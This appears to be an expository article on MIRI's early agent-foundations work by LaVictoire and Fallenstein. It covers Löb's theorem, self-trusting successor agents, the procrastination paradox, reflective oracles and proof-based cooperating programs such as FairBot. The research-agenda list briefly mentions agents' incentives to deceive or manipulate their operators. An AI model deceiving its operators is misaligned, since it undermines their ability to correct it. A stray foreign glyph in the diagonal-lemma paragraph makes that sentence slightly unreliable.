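# Patrick LaVictoire and Benya (Benja) Fallenstein on the early Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

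## Löb's theorem and the research the forum was made for

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for unfinished research on the mathematics of machines that reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opened it to the public in March 2015. Patrick LaVictoire and Benya Fallenstein, two mathematicians on MIRI's staff, wrote for it from the start. Much of their work depends on a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, so it matters to anyone who wants a machine to act only on what it can prove.

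MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name after its 2012 conference. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it turned in 2013 from public outreach to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", the problem of building a smarter-than-human machine whose goals are good for people. In *2014 in review*, MIRI said it had chosen to specialise in the technical side of aligning superintelligence, while acknowledging that forecasting, politics and nearer-term systems also raised problems. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), it counted fewer than five people working on alignment full time in mid-2014.

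According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Fallenstein holds a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna and joined the research team in 2014. MIRI (2014) announced in March of that year that it had hired her and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer. She came to the institute through its workshops, and by then had attended four and contributed to results on cooperation between programs and trust between reasoning systems. She signed her early work "Benja" and her later work "Benya".

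LaVictoire worked in academic mathematics and then in industry before joining MIRI in March 2015. The MaRDI portal's database entry *Patrick La Victoire* lists five papers from 2008 to 2012, mostly in ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that change over time. *Patrick LaVictoire*, a page in the careers directory The Org, lists a doctorate from Berkeley and a visiting post at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. LaVictoire was at the Californian company Quixey when *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) appeared, co-written with Fallenstein, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others. Before LaVictoire joined MIRI, its whole research team was Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, according to MIRI's review of 2016.

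### The technical agenda

In late 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote down what this tiny team thought it should work on. They prepared the document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute brought academic and industrial AI researchers together with the few groups that studied long-term risk. The document sets out three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make in early versions.

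They divide the work into six problem areas, four of which concern reliability:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what "the best available action" means for a deterministic program, which will in fact take only one action.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason well about mathematical facts when there is no time to work out all their consequences.
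- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself.
- **Error-tolerant agent designs:** how to remove an agent's incentives to deceive its operators or manipulate them.
- **Value specification:** how an agent could learn what to value.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that concerned alignment rather than intelligence in general, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They left out program verification, though they called it crucial, because an active community was already working on it.

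None of this work involved building anything, and Soares and Fallenstein defend that choice with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of moves and works backwards from the end. The tree is far too large to search in full, but the idea of a tree with backtracking makes practical chess programs intelligible. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similarly exact account of the problem of general intelligence before anyone had a practical system to test against it. They put the case more strongly in the first version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), where they write that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first". In the later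 version, they say this only of "certain theoretical insights".

Chess explains the interest in ideal agents, but not why so many of MIRI's ideal agents reason by formal proof. Under the online introduction to LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), a primer for newcomers, one commenter objected that nothing in AI or cognitive science indicates that agents work deductively. LaVictoire replied to a similar question that formal systems are simply the easiest place to prove theorems, a case of "looking first under the streetlight before meandering farther into the darkness". The hope was that the results would still hold once randomness and limited computing time were added. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with finite memory and speed. This is a good answer to the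 worry about unlimited resources, but it does not answer the commenter's objection, since neither version applies to a system that never searches for proofs.

### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof line by line.

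The system that matters here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol *s* for "the next number after", and symbols for addition and multiplication. The axioms are:

- *s*(x) is never 0, and if *s*(x) = *s*(y) then x = y;
- x + 0 = x, and x + *s*(y) = *s*(x + y);
- x · 0 = 0, and x · *s*(y) = (x · y) + x;
- induction: if a property that the language can express holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, then it holds of every number.

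These axioms are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel discovered that PA can also express claims about proofs if the proofs are coded as numbers. Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, numbers the symbols of the language and uses those numbers as exponents of successive primes. A string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 4 becomes 2³ · 3¹ · 5⁴, which is 15,000, and factorising 15,000 recovers the string. A whole proof gets a code number in a similar way. The claim "p is the code of a valid proof of the formula with code a" is then a claim about two numbers. A program can check it, and PA can express it and correctly prove or disprove it for any particular p and a.

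The sentence □A (read "box A") abbreviates "there is a number p that codes a proof of A in PA". It is a sentence of arithmetic, built from zero, successor, plus and times, and PA may or may not prove it. It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ A, which is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that PA proves A.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model of arithmetic. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. In 1934 Thoralf Skolem constructed other models, called nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers as well as elements larger than every ordinary number.

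We can show that such models exist by adding a new symbol c to PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of them if c stands for a large enough number, so the enlarged system is consistent. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent system of this kind has a model, and in any model of the enlarged system, c stands for an element greater than every ordinary number. The theorem also implies that PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in every model of PA, including the nonstandard ones.

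□A means that some number encodes a proof of A. In a nonstandard model, that number may be one of the extra elements. Such an element satisfies the arithmetical definition of a proof code but can't be decoded into a finite list of formulas. So □A can hold in a nonstandard model even when A has no proof.

### The theorem and its proof

PA is sound, so the sentence □A → A ("if A is provable, then A") is true for every A. One might expect PA to prove all these sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Löb showed that it proves one only in the trivial case where it already proves A itself:

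**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4. The corresponding sentence for 2 + 2 = 5 is also true, since PA has no proof that 2 + 2 = 5, but PA cannot prove that sentence.

The argument needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Given an actual proof, PA can verify its code number.
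- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). PA can verify that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A yields a proof of B.
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 again, now as a theorem inside PA.

D1 applies only to sentences that PA has proved. It does not imply the formula A → □A, which would mean that every true sentence has a proof.

The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's diagonal lemma provides. For any property F that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has property F". The construction works like a program that prints its own source code. It starts with the formula "the result of putting x's own code number into the formula with code x has property F".替Putting that formula's own code number in for x gives a sentence about itself. To prove Löb's theorem for a given A, we use a sentence L that PA proves equivalent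 to "if L is provable, then A". The proof then runs as follows.

1. PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. PA ⊢ □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. PA ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. PA ⊢ □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □A → A, the assumption of the theorem.
8. PA ⊢ □L → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. PA ⊢ L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
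10. PA ⊢ □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. PA ⊢ A, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any A, true or false, and the assumption is used only at line 7. The argument is a version of Curry's paradox, an old puzzle in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" seems to establish any A. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because PA cannot in general prove that □A implies A. If PA can prove this for a particular A, the argument works again and PA proves A.

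Nonstandard models give another view of the same fact. Suppose PA does not prove A. By Löb's theorem it does not prove □A → A either, so some model of PA makes □A true and A false. The "proof" of A in that model must be a nonstandard number. PA cannot rule out such proofs, so it cannot prove its own soundness. A program needs this assurance to rely on the proofs of a successor with the same axioms. MIRI's researchers called its absence the Löbian obstacle.

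Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Let A be a falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5. "If X, then something false" is equivalent to denying X, so □A → A is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, Löb's theorem would give a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. One reader of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* reported being stuck on this step for fifteen minutes, and LaVictoire promised to add a sentence to the text. Adding axioms does not help. If the consistency of PA is added as an axiom, the theorem applies to the enlarged system, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

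Löb also proved his theorem in a form internal to PA, namely PA ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A. Logicians take this formula as an axiom, add D1, D2, D3 and ordinary propositional logic, and call the resulting system GL, for Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves every general law about □ that PA can prove. Church points out the surprising fact that a program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, though no program can do that for PA.

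### A program that reasons about its own output

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Expressing the question as a program makes it concrete, though it looks empty at first.

Let P be a program that searches the proofs of PA in order for a proof of the sentence "P prints 1". If it finds one, it prints 1 and stops. Otherwise it searches forever. P can refer to itself by the same trick that produced L. Löb's theorem shows that P prints 1, although the code alone seems consistent with either outcome. PA can prove from the code that P would find any proof of "P prints 1" and then print 1, so PA proves "if 'P prints 1' is provable, then P prints 1". This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, with "P prints 1" as A. PA therefore proves that P prints 1, and P eventually reaches that proof and prints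 1.

Changing one detail reverses the outcome. Suppose Q searches for a proof in PA that Q prints 1, and prints 0 if it finds one. If Q found such a proof, it would print 0, and PA could prove this by checking the finite run step by step. PA would then prove both that Q prints 1 and that Q prints 0, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, Q searches forever.

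## 2012 to 2016: Fallenstein on how an agent can trust its successor

A program that can rewrite itself has to decide which rewrites to accept. In 2012, Fallenstein began studying programs that accept only rewrites they can prove safe, an approach for which Löb's theorem is an obstacle almost immediately. She published this work on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, on MIRI's website and at academic conferences, mostly before the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum existed.

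### The rule and the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its usual form in a 2013 MIRI paper. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve similar agents, and called this "tiling" because the pattern repeats. According to the LessWrong announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the work was refined at two MIRI workshops, including one in November 2012 where Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász contributed.

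Their agent has a goal G and a formal system T. It takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T of the sentence a → G, meaning "if I take action a, I achieve the goal".

Suppose the goal G is that nothing ever overwrites a certain file, and the agent is considering handing control to a successor with the same goal, the same rule and the same system T. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G. To approve the successor, it must also prove that b → G holds for whichever b the successor chooses. That requires the step "if T proves b → G, then b → G", but by Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions where it already proves b → G. So the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

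Working out b in advance would close the gap, but a parent that could check every choice beforehand would hardly need a successor. The successor will respond to observations that nobody has made yet, and it may reason much better than the parent.

In their 2014 conference paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares examined the obstacle in a slightly more practical design. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component suggests an action along with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action.

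A human designer can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback, provided T is sound. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design. If T had an axiom that its own proofs about the successor's actions are true, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let PA(n+1) be PA(n) plus the assumption that whatever PA(n) proves is true. An agent that uses PA(7) can then trust one that uses PA(6), which can trust one that uses PA(5). After seven handovers the sequence reaches PA(0) and stops, because the last agent "has run out of math to believe in", as Fallenstein put it in 2012.

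### The 5-and-10 problem

At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein checked whether the tiling rule was open to a different failure and found that it was not, though a natural extension of the rule was. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013), a two-page note on MIRI's website, starts from an earlier agent, designed by Vladimir Slepnev, that can take 5 or 10. For each option, the agent looks for a proof of the utility it would get from that option, then takes the one with the higher proven utility.

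Taking 10 is obviously better. But suppose the agent first finds proofs of these two sentences:

- if I take 5, my utility is 5;
- if I take 10, my utility is 1.

The agent therefore takes 5. Since it does not take 10, the second sentence has a false "if" part, which makes the whole sentence true in ordinary logic. The proof thus leads the agent to make the choice that makes its conclusion true. Slepnev had constructed a concrete agent that does this even though its proof system is sound.

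Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent is safe from this because it needs a proof only about the action it takes. For that action the "if" part is true, so if the proof system is sound, the "then" part must be true as well. An agent that aims only for a utility of at least some fixed amount, such as 7, is safe for the same reason.

The same problem arises when an agent compares actions. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, so an alternative is to have them look for one that is better than a fallback. Fallenstein called such agents "meliorizers". An agent whose fallback is to take 10 may prove that if it takes 10, it gets 1, and so take 5 instead. The proved statement is then true only because the agent doesn't take 10. The 2014 paper with Soares also compares actions with a fallback, but it assumes a function that gives the expected utility of every action. This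 avoids the false "if" but leaves open where such a function would come from. LaVictoire and others met the problem of false "ifs" in modal UDT, a decision theory written in the logic of provability.

### A parameter that counts down

Fallenstein posted her own answer to the Löbian obstacle, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, on LessWrong in August 2012, before the tiling paper. She was responding to a talk by Yudkowsky on open problems. She called the idea the "parametric polymorphism trick", and it later became known as model polymorphism.

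She tested it on a game in which an opponent shows you the source code of a program, and you can take your winnings, double your score or self-destruct. If you double, you accept the program, and it makes the next move in your place, responding to a new program that the opponent chooses. You should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs with the same property.

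A program is safe for n steps if no chain of accepted programs starting from it leads to self-destruction within n moves. Every program is trivially safe for 0 steps.

Fallenstein's formal system, which we can again call T, is Peano arithmetic with one extra symbol, K, which stands for a number that the system never specifies. For every sentence C, T has this trust axiom:

**If K > 0 and T proves C, then C holds with K − 1 in place of K.**

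The agent doubles its score if it finds a proof in T that the program on offer is "safe for K steps". Otherwise it takes its winnings.

Suppose agent A accepts program B, B accepts C and C accepts D, and all of them use this same rule. Read K as 3:

1. A has accepted B, so T proves "B is safe for K steps". By the trust axiom, B is safe for 2 steps.
2. B has accepted C, so T proves "C is safe for K steps". With one move used up we read K as 2, and the axiom makes C safe for 1 step.
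3. C has accepted D. With K read as 1, the axiom makes D safe for 0 steps, which promises nothing. At K = 0 the axiom has no effect at all.

So the first three moves, by A, B and C, involve no self-destruction. None of the programs stores a counter or uses a weaker system than its parent. The proofs use the symbol K without giving it a specific value, so they also work if we read K as 3,000. Any disaster would have to happen after some finite number of moves, and we can always read K as a larger number.

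The agent A can also approve itself. T can prove that A accepts only programs that T proves safe for K steps. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. If K > 0, the trust axiom implies that every program A accepts is safe for K − 1 steps. A itself never self-destructs, so A is safe for K steps.

We can show by induction that T is sound whichever natural number K stands for. When K = 0, the trust axioms are trivially true. Suppose all of T's theorems are true when K = n. If T proves C, then C is true when K = n, so C with K − 1 in place of K is true when K = n + 1, as the trust axiom requires. Löb's theorem does not make T inconsistent, because T does not prove its own soundness unconditionally. T proves that it is consistent if K > 0, but it cannot prove that K > 0, since K can be 0.

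Fallenstein's first proof failed. Her second handled reasoning about one particular sentence but not about "any program p that I might accept", which the agent also needs. A third version, also posted on LessWrong that month, let the axiom cover statements with a free variable.

With this trick, the agent can prove that it is safe for K steps, but its designer has to reason outside T to conclude that it is safe forever. Goals also have to be stated in a form that can count down. For sentences that do not mention K, Fallenstein's first system proves nothing beyond what PA(1) proves, which she called "rather weak". Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, had found a rival solution in which programs recognise their own code, and he asked for a problem that only polymorphism could solve. Fallenstein did not have one at the time. She also wondered whether the approach was "just a hack", since the game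 leaves out the harder problem of comparing expected utilities before and after a rewrite.

### Inside a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented the idea in working software. Ramana Kumar was a computer scientist at Cambridge and a MIRI research associate. They used the proof assistant HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof written in higher-order logic (HOL). They presented the paper at a conference on interactive theorem proving in August 2015.

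Kumar and others had already built a copy of HOL inside HOL and proved that every statement provable in this inner copy is true in all of its models. Fallenstein and Kumar added a way to construct a model in which a statement of inner HOL means the same as its counterpart outside. If the statement is provable in inner HOL, it is true in that model, so its counterpart outside is true.

Gödel's theorem means that the outer system can do this only by assuming something that the inner one does not. Here the assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size of infinity too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. With one such cardinal, HOL can accept the conclusions of proofs that assume none, and with n + 1 of them, nested, it can accept the conclusions of proofs that assume n.

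So far this is the PA(7) chain again. To get polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar replaced the fixed number with a variable t. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install updates to itself, including updates to its own updating mechanism. It installs an update only if it has a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies that the update is safe for t further updates. The outer system needs one more cardinal than the proof assumes, but installing the update also leaves one fewer update to account for, so the two changes cancel and the same argument works for the next update. For each t the proof builds a slightly different model, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

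To cover every t at once, they need a still stronger assumption, such as the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. This is an inaccessible cardinal that has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists use that assumption fairly often, but it is a strong one to need for protecting a file.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein wanted hands-on experience because theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The worst of those difficulties came from HOL's type system, which past theory had given no reason to expect. The result was about 1,800 lines of code that generate proofs, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script, and it contained no agent. The paper's simplest concrete example replaces the operating system's safety property with the statement that one number is not the successor of another. Toy agents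 were to be the next stage, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, assessed this paper in 2016 along with four other MIRI results. Its reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but made a notable exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The one outside reviewer of that paper thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. But this praise applies more to the software than to the idea of polymorphism. In its published replies to the reviews, MIRI said it had submitted the paper mainly for Kumar's contributions to the theorem prover. Open Philanthropy's advisers also agreed that research of this kind was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

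### The procrastination paradox

A solution to the Löbian obstacle can also give an agent too much trust in its successors. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
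2. If I have such a proof, its conclusion is true, because I can trust my own proofs.
3. Either way someone presses the button, so I can wait.

The agent reasons the same way at every step, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot take the step in line 2, so it has no justification for waiting and presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle is useful in this case because it prevents the endless delay.

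Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong turned the story into a theorem, which Yudkowsky wrote up for MIRI in 2013. It concerns an infinite computable list of formal systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all of which extend Peano arithmetic. If each system proves that the next is sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary numbers, and any models they have are nonstandard.

To see why, suppose each system Tₙ has an agent n, which waits if Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent presses the button, and presses it otherwise. Tₙ can prove that either agent n presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent does. Because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it can conclude in the second case that a later agent does press. Tₙ therefore proves that agent n or a later agent presses the button.

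The same is true of every system on the list. Tₙ₊₁ proves that agent n + 1 or a later agent presses the button, which is exactly the condition for agent n to wait. So all the agents wait, and every system has proved something false. Each system can also verify, one agent at a time, that agent 0 waits, agent 1 waits and so on. A model in which somebody presses the button must therefore contain an agent whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

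The theorem does not rule out more limited kinds of trust. Fallenstein and Soares report an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each trusts the next about statements of the form "at every time, some condition holds", where a program can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, because a violation would show up at some definite time, but "someone eventually presses the button" cannot. The theorem does not rule out model polymorphism either, because a waiting agent would have to prove that someone presses the button within K steps, which is false when K is 0.

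### Reflective oracles

Giving up proofs does not remove the paradox. Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that reasons with probabilities, partly to get around Löb's theorem, but the paradox arises there in almost the same form. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, showed in a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum that it also arises with reflective oracles.

A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015, is an idealised device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p, answers no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. This randomness keeps the oracle consistent even when a program queries it about itself and does the opposite. For example, a program could query whether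 it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

The device is useful for describing agents that reason about each other as equals. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it in a conference paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players who learn about one another by Bayesian reasoning need to give some probability, a grain of truth, to their opponents' actual strategies. If a player considers every computable strategy an opponent might use, its own best strategy is generally not computable, so an opponent who reasons in the same way falls outside the set it considers. With a reflective oracle, the best response to players who use the oracle is another strategy that uses the oracle, so it stays within the set.

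Taylor's post gives an oracle to each agent in the endless line. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and otherwise it may either press or wait. If the probability that agent n or a later one presses were below 1, the probability for the agents after n would also be below 1, so agent n would have to press, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore tell every agent that a later one will certainly press. No agent is then required to press, so it is consistent for all of them to wait.

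Fallenstein suggested restricting what the agents want, so that actions far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. In the original story, a press is worth the same at step ten or step ten billion, and worth nothing only if it never comes. If the value of a press instead shrinks towards zero with time, waiting reduces that value at every step. Her 2014 paper with Soares had already used discounted utility, which lets the agent state what it needs to prove in the form that sound systems can trust.

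One commenter on the forum asked whether anyone really has such preferences, that is, whether there is a time t such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts until t and then dies is almost as good as one that goes on indefinitely. Someone who thinks there is no such time has the kind of goal that the repair excludes. Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs an infinite line of agents, and if the line has a last member, somebody presses the button. The defence was that people see immediately that they should press it even in the infinite case, so a theory that misses this doesn't capture how they reason. That seems a fair reason to study the paradox, but a weaker reason to expect a real machine to fall into it.

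### Later work on self-trust

One of the five results that Open Philanthropy looked at in 2016, logical induction, was still unpublished. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI released it as a paper that September. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. No efficient strategy for betting against its probabilities can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

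A logical inductor learns to trust its later self, which bears directly on Fallenstein's problem. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above p, is about p or more. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since the inductor never has to prove that it is sound. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs. It does not choose actions or build successors, so on its own it is not a tiling agent.

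Work on tiling has continued. *Seeking collaborators*, a 2024 appeal for help with the problem, defines a set of properties as tiling if, when both predecessor and successor have them, no self-modification will change them. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, assuming among other things that the agent knows what its future self will judge to be the best choice.

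That is a strong assumption about a successor that may be more capable. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes on the paper, relaxes it. If the agent's error about that future choice is at most ε, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. The agent ends up leaving itself alone only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across the modifications it could make.

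## 2013 to 2015: LaVictoire on programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from vouching for a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it can help two programs cooperate in a game. If each program cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, both find the proof. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and four others developed this idea at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013.

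### Beyond exact copies

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, describes it in terms of money. Each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets $1 more by defecting.

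In the program version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that if both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another.

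Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of the Berkeley workshop. CliqueBot is "unexploitable", meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But two CliqueBots that differ only in how they number logical symbols will defect against each other. Adding a list of approved opponents helps a little, but then someone has to do all the reasoning in advance. Simulating the opponent doesn't work, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

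### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Since PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with their code. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

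1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, by inspecting the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. If a program instead defects only when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, then by the same argument two copies of it defect.

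FairBots can also cooperate when they use different programming languages or even different formal systems. A FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that assumes PA is consistent, because both systems contain PA and the four lines above use only PA.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets $3 when it could have had $4. Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting CooperateBot seems unkind because we think of programs as people. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, which would give it a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Technically, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, but you wouldn't infect your friends to repay it.

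### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent only if it passes two checks:

- **Cooperation check:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot check:** PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. In general, PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. The DefectBot check needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

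We can work out what PrudentBot does by evaluating its formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence □A is true there, including "PA proves a contradiction". Level 0 corresponds to nonstandard models in which PA appears inconsistent. For the sentences that describe these programs, PA proves exactly those true at every level, and PA+1 proves those true from level 1 upwards. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value is what the program does.

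For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything is provable, and defects from level 1 upwards. The DefectBot check uses PA+1, which excludes level 0, so FairBot passes. CooperateBot fails, but only from level 2 upwards, because the check at each level covers only the levels below it, excluding level 0.

| Opponent | Cooperation check | DefectBot check | PrudentBot at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Final result |
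|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | passes at every level | passes at every level | C, C, C, C | both cooperate, $3 each |
| PrudentBot | passes at every level | passes at every level | C, C, C, C | both cooperate, $3 each |
| CooperateBot | passes at every level | fails from level 2 | C, C, D, D | PrudentBot gets $4, CooperateBot $0 |
| DefectBot | fails from level 1 | passes at every level | C, D, D, D | both defect, $1 each |

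If PrudentBot used plain PA for the DefectBot check, it would defect against a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, and a proof in plain PA has to cover that level, so the copy would fail the check from level 1 upwards.

Barasz and colleagues call programs of this kind modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. It therefore treats two opponents the same way if they provably behave alike, however different their code. CliqueBot doesn't do this, so it is not a modal agent.

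A modal agent needs to refer to DefectBot or some similar third party to provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X refers to no third party and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's play against X, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

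### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but no program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the game to modal agents does not help much. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards what looks like the worst play against DefectBot.

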